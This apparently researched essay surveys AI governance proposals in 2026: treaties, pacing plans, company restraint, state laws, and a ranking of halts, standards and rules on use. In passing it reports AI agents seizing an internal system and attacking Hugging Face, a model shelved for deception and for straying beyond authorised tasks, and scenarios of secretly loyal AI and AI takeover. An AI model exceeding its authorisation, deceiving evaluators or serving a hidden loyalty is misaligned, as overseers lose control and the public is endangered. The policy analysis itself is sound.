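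| MacAskill's convention | All frontier development for one month, then whatever the delegates agree | An expert panel decides when to begin, and countries must show that they have paused | They cannot send delegates, and later treaties could add penalties |

#### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, which the public could download in 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so developers could no longer train models on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

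Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. On the assumption used earlier, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit. Governments would use sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies to search for existing chips. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that worked on the chips themselves.

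The ban on research is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. They dislike restricting research but think the alternative is worse, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers or should want to.

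If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a rogue project. This last resort resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent, but the members would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation. Members would get little warning if a country with many chips decided to leave. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could give members a decade or more of warning, because the country would have to rebuild them first. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI.

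The treaty may also be too late in its present form. It concentrates on training because its drafters wanted to stop before any system could do much of AI research by itself. After that point, they write, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more intrusive. Amodei reports that AI is already helping to build its successors, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of those controls.

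Some critics, such as the American defence think tank NIPP (2026), reject the whole approach. NIPP argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the inputs to it, such as chips, factories and talented people. But the treaty would count chips. NIPP also objects that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. If the inspections worked, China would have to stop too, but the United States would still give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

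#### Plan A

Plan A allows much more development than the treaty. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario, describes rapid growth in the early 2030s and a pause in the middle of the decade, when AI systems are about as capable as human geniuses. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, and companies then deploy millions of these systems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, but change is still fast. Only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the plan.

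The two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips, using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. The aim is a "trustless" agreement, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains as one neither side could break even if it wanted to.

How long that would last depends on the 1.5% of chips that are hidden. Algorithms would have to become 67 times more efficient for the hidden chips to do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take less than four years. If it grew 1.5 times a year, it would take about ten, which is roughly the plan's estimate of how long governments have before untrackable computing power becomes feasible. A long agreement therefore needs to slow research on algorithms or keep new algorithms secret. The monitored projects would still be far ahead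 of the hidden ones, which might help people defend themselves, but a superintelligence that came second could be dangerous too.

Many readers objected that tracking chips would create an Orwellian surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies with a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley greet obvious regulations with speeches about world dictatorship. The reply is fair for rules on large data centres, which governments can inspect without watching ordinary people. It is less convincing for rules on the work of individual researchers, and any plan meant to last ten years will probably have to consider such rules.

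Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deeper problem is deciding what the bargain should be, since verification can only show whether each side is keeping it. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would regard it as containment. The same difficulty appears in earlier models of the race, where a country that expects to stay behind has more reason to gamble.

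#### MacAskill's convention

MacAskill avoids some of these problems by asking for much less at the start. Experts would choose a threshold in advance, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data as a guide. The United States would promise that American companies would stop frontier development for a month once a panel declared that AI had crossed the threshold. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and whatever else had become urgent.

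A month is short enough for a country with a longer lead to stay ahead. MacAskill thinks a date that everyone has prepared for would make it easier for politicians to act, and that by then the danger would be clearer and AI could help the delegates. The leading country would also have a selfish reason to take part, because its rivals would be less likely to steal its models or attack it. He suggests that AI researchers could pressure the government by refusing to work after the threshold unless it kept its promise.

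However, the hardest problem for MacAskill's plan comes after the convention. If the United States soon became far more powerful than everyone else, nobody could make it honour the treaties. He replies that it might honour them voluntarily, or that the delegates could agree to continue AI development as an international project. He takes some comfort from treaties that worked, such as those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. But the United States did not expect to outgrow every other party to those treaties within a few years.

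The convention's usefulness also depends on the speed of takeoff. It would come too late in a takeoff lasting days, and MacAskill considers it unnecessary in a very slow one. A commenter on the note worried that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an intelligence explosion that never came, or that the panel might declare one too early. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the more pressing problem is that governments may need the panel before they have created it.

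### Amodei's pacing plan

No government has adopted any of these designs, but the idea of slowing down became much more respectable during 2026. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, two months after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, Amodei set out a plan with three steps:

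- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the same sort of access that its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
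- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, with due attention to the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, who provide information but do not limit development. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

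Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, who used to review foreign investments for the US Treasury, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors make slowing down harder. AI stocks fell after the leaders' statements, and spending on AI was on course to reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in the following year.

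Antitrust law is also an obstacle to coordination between companies, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. Amodei acknowledged from the start that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers sued those four companies on 18 September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

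For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against the kind of agreement that would get the companies out of their prisoner's dilemma. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this difficulty because the companies would not need an agreement.

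### The response from governments

World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later in September. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute describes a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. The UN Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

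Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted enforceable rules: licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He would also bar companies from national markets if they fail to meet basic safety requirements. A group of countries could impose such a ban without American consent, since AI companies want access to their customers. The ban would not prevent a company from developing a dangerous model at home.

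On 29 September, Trump brought the companies together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

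Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said it showed that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it leaves room for stricter rules.

The White House had been working on a way to vet frontier models before their release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know. Secret tests could still catch a dangerous model, but they cannot reassure a rival government, or a competitor outside the group, that American companies are holding back.

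During a Chinese state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not limit AI development. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at the summit. IFP recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid progress and to prepare methods of verification. This would make a slowdown possible sooner without committing either country to one.

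### What the companies have done

OpenAI gave the clearest example of a company acting on a bad test result. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

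OpenAI chose this limit on release, and no law required it to run the tests or act on them. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The system may have worked as it should, if OpenAI used the extra weeks to fix the problem. But a company could also keep retraining a model until it passed the tests, without removing the tendency they were supposed to detect. Outsiders would need to see much more of the training to tell which had happened.

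Anthropic has gone further in slowing its own development. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about the race, but by Lifland's estimate such a delay barely postpones the automation of AI research.

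Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

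That reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would have made the race worse. But readers have to take METR's word for conclusions whose evidence they can't examine, and METR itself was quite uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. Carlsmith describes the same problem on a larger scale for international approval. METR's arrangement also suggests a partial solution, in which inspectors see the secrets and report only their verdict. Rivals would accept the verdict only if they trusted the inspectors, and a Chinese company might not trust an American non-profit.

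The assessment also cast doubt on how much pacing had achieved. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year. A company can delay each model by a few weeks and still speed up overall if its models do more and more of the research.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Most of these would produce information, but a speed limit would restrict development directly. He wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from negligence lawsuits. He still calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", although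 he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz agrees with him about state laws and liability, but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He argues that by competing at the frontier to set an example, the company encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example to some extent without being in the lead. If so, the case for staying ahead needs another reason, such as his fear that an authoritarian state would reach superintelligence first.

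### Bills and state laws

The most direct limit under discussion in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027. To become law, that ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

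A US ban would be much easier to enforce than a treaty, since the government could inspect American data centres and prosecute American executives. It would also bind the companies now in the lead. But unless other countries joined, any one of them could undermine the ban by continuing development, and by the draft treaty's estimate the United States would gain about six months.

The laws that states have already passed ask for much less:

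| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for large developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

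All three mainly require disclosure. They don't specify how safe a model must be or limit how quickly a company may build the next one. New York's fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and negligible for one that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

The laws make it harder for companies to keep failures secret. OpenAI's agents had gained control of an internal system more than two weeks before Hugging Face shut them out. If a 72-hour reporting deadline applied to such an incident, regulators could learn of it while it was still going on, but only if the company had noticed it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.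 Auditors would check whether a company was following its published framework, so they could find it fully compliant even if the framework was weak.

### Is restraint beginning to work?

An optimist can point to how much changed in a few months. Unlike the teams in Intelligence Rising, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 while competing with each other, and their leaders asked for rules that would bind the companies. Outside evaluators now work inside a leading company. One state has made audits compulsory, and members of Congress are debating a ban that few politicians would have considered two years earlier. Institutions often begin as voluntary practices that a law later makes universal.

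The sceptical reading fits the evidence on development better. Companies delayed releases and one training run, but a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The company that called most strongly for a slower pace doubled its own pace. The White House accord is voluntary, the state laws require information, and the only bill that would stop superintelligence has not passed. Amodei's evaluators have started work, but his plan for coordination among companies has led to an unenforceable accord and a lawsuit, and the coordination he hoped for with China has so far consisted of a hotline.

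It is also hard to know why the companies held back. They faced lawsuits, an alarmed public and the prospect of regulation, and Anthropic was about to go public. These pressures can support restraint as effectively as good intentions can, but they could fade if a year passes without another serious incident.

The hardest test of a company's limits is whether it would keep a highly capable model out of use, even internally, while a less careful rival overtook it. No company has yet faced that test, and Anthropic's current policy does not commit it to holding back in that situation. Until a law or an agreement also covers the rival, a company that holds back may only give that rival the lead.

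## Which governance proposals should come first?

Most of the limits in these bills and treaties are meant to stop a misaligned superintelligence. If developers solve alignment, the system will do what somebody tells it, and the danger will come from that person. No government has the time or support to pass everything at once, so the rules it starts with should depend on whether it expects alignment to succeed.

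### What an obedient AI could do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI could also lead to catastrophe. An AGI that pursues one group's goals gives no weight to what outsiders want, so the group can use it against everyone else. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that an aligned one could do so for its owners.

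In principle, developers could avoid this by aligning the system with everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that such alignment would last, because the techniques that align a system can also realign it. A small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Users can trick a model, thieves can retrain a stolen copy, and a government can force a company's engineers to change the original.

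An AGI that refused harmful orders would offer some protection. But many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can change their goals from outside. Corrigibility protects against misalignment because developers can fix their mistakes. It would also suit a dictator, because the system wouldn't resist his changes either. Somebody has to decide who may correct the system and who supervises them, and engineers can't settle that alone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary AI. A system can pursue exactly the goals its makers chose, and be open to inspection, while serving one group at the expense of others.

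Criminals would benefit as well. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills that a chatbot can't fully supply. An AGI would by definition know everything a capable team of experts knows, and it might control robots able to do the laboratory work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that if its safeguards still had gaps, somebody would eventually use it to cause a catastrophe.

Coups and dictatorships usually need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a ruler with a loyal force of drones and robots would have much less to fear from police and soldiers. The plotters could also start outside government. *AI Behind Closed Doors*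 (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begin using it to gain power.

Other people might not notice until it was too late. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about AI systems secretly loyal to one person while pretending to respect the law. An AI workforce might descend from a few models, so somebody who tampered with those few could control all of it. The resulting regime might also be unusually stable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies, so the staff would always stay loyal.

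Rulers have long guarded against coups by dividing armed force among rival organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this idea to AI, but warns that it works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. For example, letting three agencies each shut down a military AI system would be little help if all three relied on the same cloud provider and that provider joined a coup.

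Laws can do more to prevent misuse of AI than to prevent a sudden AI takeover. Society can do very little to stop a superintelligence that seeks control once it has escaped. Misuse depends on who has access to the system and who monitors them, and laws can change both.

### Can these problems wait for an aligned superintelligence?

Someone can accept all of this and still defend a more careful form of the priority claim, that people should work only on alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this argument, which they present as a dilemma. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will need to worry about human dictators. If it is aligned, people can ask it how to prevent a dictatorship. On this argument, the other problems can wait in either case.

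MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for more advanced AI. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon search much faster. But leaving all governance to later AI overlooks the period when AI is powerful enough to help with a coup but not yet wise or trusted enough to help prevent one. They expect human power grabs to become possible before an AI takeover does, because an AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. If the plotters controlled a later superintelligence, it wouldn't restore the old government.

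Some opportunities will also disappear early. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important agreement on space has remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. New institutions take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so today's appointments affect who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

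The best time to agree on sharing power is before anyone knows who will win the race, because the winner would no longer have a selfish reason to share. Suppose China thinks it has a 20% chance of winning and taking everything. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources would probably be worth much more to it than that gamble, because additional resources matter less the more a country already has. If the value of resources grows with their square root, for example, and having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. The United States could make the same calculation with its own odds.

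MacAskill and Moorhouse also think developers should decide in advance what an aligned AI would do when its instructions conflict. For example, a model might have orders to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president might then tell it to do something that may be unconstitutional. They accept the main point of the values claim, that this decision is useless without a way to put it into an AI, but a developer who finds a way will need to have made the decision already.

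All of these replies assume that alignment has a reasonable chance of success. If it were almost certain to fail, there would almost certainly be no obedient superintelligence for rules on use to govern, though those rules might still prevent a coup with weaker AI. The right priorities therefore depend on how likely alignment is to succeed.

### A worked ranking

The following example uses invented numbers to compare a halt to development, required safety standards and rules on use. A good outcome here means that humanity survives and no small group gains permanent control. The table shows how many percentage points each proposal would add to the chance of a good outcome if governments adopted it:

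| Proposal | Alignment is hard | Alignment is moderately difficult | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to development | +40 | +20 | −10 |
| Required safety standards | +2 | +25 | +2 |
| Rules on use | 0 | +10 | +30 |

Safety standards help most if alignment is moderately hard, because good methods exist but careless companies might skip them. If alignment is harder than that, no known method works, and if it is easy, companies would get it right anyway. A halt does harm if alignment is easy because it delays a safe technology, perhaps long enough for a less democratic government to catch up.

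To rank the proposals, we multiply each gain by the chance of that column and add the results. If the odds of hard, moderate and easy alignment are 40%, 40% and 20%, a halt is worth:

(0.4 × 40) + (0.4 × 20) + (0.2 × −10) = 22 points

The next table also gives the results for someone who thinks alignment is probably easy. Its last two rows assume that governments have a 10% chance of adopting a halt and a 50% chance of adopting each of the others:

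| Odds of hard / moderate / easy | Chance of adoption | Halt | Standards | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Certain | 22 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | Certain | 7 | 11.2 | 19 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 10% for a halt, 50% for the others | 2.2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 10% for a halt, 50% for the others | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |

Each proposal ranks first in at least one row. If the chance of moderate difficulty stays at 40% and adoption is certain, a halt is best when the chance of hard alignment is above 25%, and rules on use are best below that. With the lower chances of adoption, standards are best when the chance of hard alignment is above 36%, and rules on use are best below that. So two people could agree on every number in the first table and still disagree about what to do, because one is more pessimistic about alignment or adoption.

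The last two rows can mislead a campaigner, though. The value of a campaign depends on how much it changes the chance of adoption, and it isn't always hard to make an unlikely policy more likely. At the first odds, each percentage point added to the chance of a halt is worth 0.22 points, compared with 0.112 for standards. Campaigning for a halt is therefore better if it raises the chance of adoption at least about half as much as campaigning for standards would.

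Finding out how hard alignment is before choosing a proposal would also be valuable. Someone who knew could pick the best proposal in each column and gain an average of 32 points under the first set of odds, 10 more than by always choosing a halt. This is a good reason to fund research into the difficulty of alignment and to build the means to stop development before deciding whether to use them.

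The proposals can support one another, although they compete in the example. A halt could give researchers time to find methods that standards would later require, and rules on use could reassure a government that its rival won't exploit the halt to prepare a takeover.

### How the main positions fit

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends campaigning for a pause. One commenter thought alignment was easier than the post suggested, and another replied that governance would come first either way. The first answered that the difficulty of alignment still affects which kind of governance to work on.

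Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban first, which makes sense if alignment is almost certainly hard. In the hard column, a halt with a 10% chance of adoption is worth 4 points, compared with 1 for standards and 0 for rules on use. If alignment must be either hard or moderately difficult, a halt stays ahead as long as the chance that it is hard is above about 78%. People who share their pessimism shouldn't abandon a ban just because it is unlikely to be adopted, but those who think hard alignment is only somewhat more likely than not may have good reason to start with standards.

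Greenblatt puts more weight on feasibility when he recommends concentrating on work inside AI companies. A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the AI Alignment Forum shows why. It gives Plan A, which involves strong international cooperation, a 5% chance of happening, and Plan D, which roughly describes the world of 2025, a 45% chance. Plan D accounts for about 20 of the 38 percentage points of takeover risk in the table. Reducing the risk under Plan D by a tenth would therefore remove 2 points, while eliminating the risk under Plan A would remove only 0.35.

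*Ten people on the inside* therefore recommends research on safety techniques that companies can use on a low budget. If a reckless company is ahead, more responsible ones could work on methods for it to copy. This strategy takes the political situation mostly as given, but people can also try to change that situation. Greenblatt himself helped write the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes that scenario as combining a slowdown with spreading power widely and keeping changes reversible. The combination therefore protects against both misalignment and a coup, and would be valuable in all three columns. Its weak point is that it may not be adopted. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

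### Alignment research or governance?

Some people would put regulation before alignment research. They argue that one aligned superintelligence doesn't make the world safe, because somebody else can still build a misaligned one. Yudkowsky's early answer was a *pivotal act*, in which the first aligned system would do something drastic, such as destroying the world's advanced chips, so that nobody could build another. The leading companies don't seem to be planning this, so even if one of them solved alignment, governments would need rules to restrain everyone else. Rules strong enough to do that could also restrain the leading companies, which would keep people safe without anyone solving alignment.

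The last step is hard because leading companies may welcome a law that restrains only their competitors, but they will fight one that stops them too. The rules would also have to work indefinitely, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could enforce a permanent ban. An aligned AI might make enforcement easier by finding dangerous projects, or might defend people against the systems those projects produce. Alignment research is therefore useful even to someone who relies mainly on regulation.

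People who would put technical work first are more pessimistic about politics. AI companies can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, so safety campaigners may lose any lobbying contest with them. But companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, so they would probably adopt a cheap way to align AI if researchers found one.

The record so far only partly supports this hope. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59%, so even the leader could improve a great deal without new research. The essay also criticises the lack of a ready-made version of constitutional classifiers, which are filters against dangerous requests, for other companies to use more than a year after Anthropic's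 paper on them. Each safety team had to repeat the work. In this case, companies may have been willing to adopt the method but had nobody to coordinate them.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom the essay quotes, used to think that reducing the risk of misalignment would take a brilliant insight. He now thinks that roughly 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but he has become much less confident that companies will take them. If he is right, the next dollar might do more good if spent on persuading companies than on extending his list. The list may not be enough for a superintelligence, however, and the essay accepts that nobody has a robust method for aligning one.

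The essay also argues for shifting resources within AI governance from research to advocacy. By its figures, the United States has about 203 full-time AI governance researchers but only 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. It recommends equal numbers, which would require about 73 researchers to switch, or even three advocates for each researcher. As evidence of neglect, it reports that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI clearly described the danger as existential.

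The author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and admits the conflict of interest. The essay also cites a discouraging study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that advocates must repeat their message many times, but the result could equally mean that extra advocates would achieve little. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has warned that campaigns without concrete proposals can make things worse by encouraging people to race or to found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. The author replies that campaigners now have many concrete proposals.

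Dean Ball, another critic, fears that early laws would lock in a bad approach. The essay argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing an imperfect law. Ball thinks the risk is much lower, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely misalignment is to end in disaster.

The same disagreement lies behind an exchange that began with an essay by the computer scientist Stephen Casper. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities when its users want it to. Nuclear technology still endangers people because of how states behave, which engineers cannot fix. He argues that alignment would make people safe only if those who control AI are reliably responsible and AI's combined effects on society cause no disaster. He therefore wants safety efforts to focus on government expertise, transparency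 and accountability, and preparation for disasters. He also notes that it is convenient for AI companies to present the problem as one they can solve themselves while becoming enormously powerful.

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment, agreed that institutions are necessary but thought Casper was treating alignment as optional. Byrnes argued that to avoid extinction, people must either never build a superintelligence or both develop adequate safety practices and make sure everyone follows them. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without proper containment, but inventing better containment is still worthwhile. Different people can work on the technology and on the rules for using it.

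Casper replied that existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. Byrnes strongly disagreed but called the position coherent. If Casper is right, more alignment research adds little and may help companies build dangerous systems sooner. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face makes his view harder to defend. However, better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented that attack, and these depend partly on institutional discipline.

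A third participant thought that systems much smarter than people would solve most of today's coordination problems, so Casper's struggle would last a few decades at most. That may be true in the long run, but institutions would still have to survive until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this difficulty for anyone who wants to leave these problems to a future AI.

Alignment and governance are also less of an either/or choice than these arguments suggest. Funders can easily move money between them, but few people are equally good at machine learning and at persuading politicians. A funder who moved the entire budget to one side would soon run out of suitable people to hire, and a good researcher who became a poor lobbyist would help neither cause.

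### Measures that help in most cases

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so it makes sense to look for measures that don't depend on the answer. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends combining actions that rely on different assumptions. Suppose each of three actions works if its own assumption is true, and each assumption has an independent 60% chance of being true. A plan that needs all three actions to work has a 22% chance of success, while a plan that needs at least one to work has a 94% chance.

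Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for *uniform improvements*, which reduce one of two risks, AI takeover or human misuse, without increasing the other. Their examples include easing competition between developers, requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release, and making companies liable for harm. They think social measures are more often uniform improvements than technical ones, which is an argument for governance even if nobody knows which risk is greater.

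The next table applies the same test to several policies. The entries are rough judgements about the usual effect of each policy:

| Measure | If alignment is hard | If alignment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring computing power | Helps to show whether anyone is breaking a halt | Can reveal a secret military or criminal project |
| Securing model weights | Stops a reckless developer from catching up by theft | Stops criminals from removing a model's safeguards |
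| Outside inspection of AI companies | Can reveal that a company has ignored a failed safety test | Can reveal that insiders are planning to seize power |
| Preserving a national lead | Helps if the leader slows down, but can intensify the race | Can protect democracies, or give one government unchecked power |
| Publishing model weights | Helps independent researchers, but also careless developers | Spreads power, but also helps criminals |

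Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are worth protecting in nearly every case. A thief who obtains them has almost the same control over the model as its designers, without paying to train it. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists information security among its main recommendations, along with standards and monitoring, and observes that people worried about AI have given both little attention. Protecting weights will be difficult, since even the US National Security Agency and Google have suffered serious breaches.

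Security and monitoring both carry risks. Under strict secrecy, fewer people can notice if a company's leaders start to misuse its AI, which is the danger in the scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A government that knows where every advanced chip is could use that information to seize them. Independent inspectors would reduce both problems, so better security should come with outside inspection, and no single agency should own the records of computing power.

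### Measures that can do more harm than good

Other measures help in some circumstances and do harm in others. Extra money for alignment research, for example, reduces the risk that AI will escape control, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it can also make AI more useful to people with bad intentions. That added risk of misuse seems worth accepting while alignment is unsolved, since an AI that nobody can control may be at least as dangerous as one controlled by the wrong person. The risk is harder to justify if alignment turns out to be easy and coups are the main threat.

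MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that making some progress on algorithms sooner could slow the most dangerous period later, because AI systems would have fewer easy improvements left to find when they took over the research. Institutions would then face a longer and gentler transition. MIRI's draft treaty, however, would ban much of the same research. A smoother transition could be worth an earlier start if alignment is easy or moderately difficult, but if alignment is hard, starting earlier would leave researchers with less time than they need.

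Support for a careful AI company raises a similar problem. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful projects among the things that could help, and acknowledges that many of its readers think such projects do more harm than good. Such a company can develop safety methods and show others how to use them, but it also adds another strong competitor to the race, and its supporters are betting that it will stay careful under competitive pressure.

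A government makes the same bet, with much more at stake, when it tries to preserve a national lead, for instance with export controls on chips. If alignment is moderately difficult, a lead can allow time for safety work. If alignment is hard, the lead may be too short and mainly speed up the race. If alignment is easy, the lead determines who controls superintelligence, which may be good or bad for everyone else.

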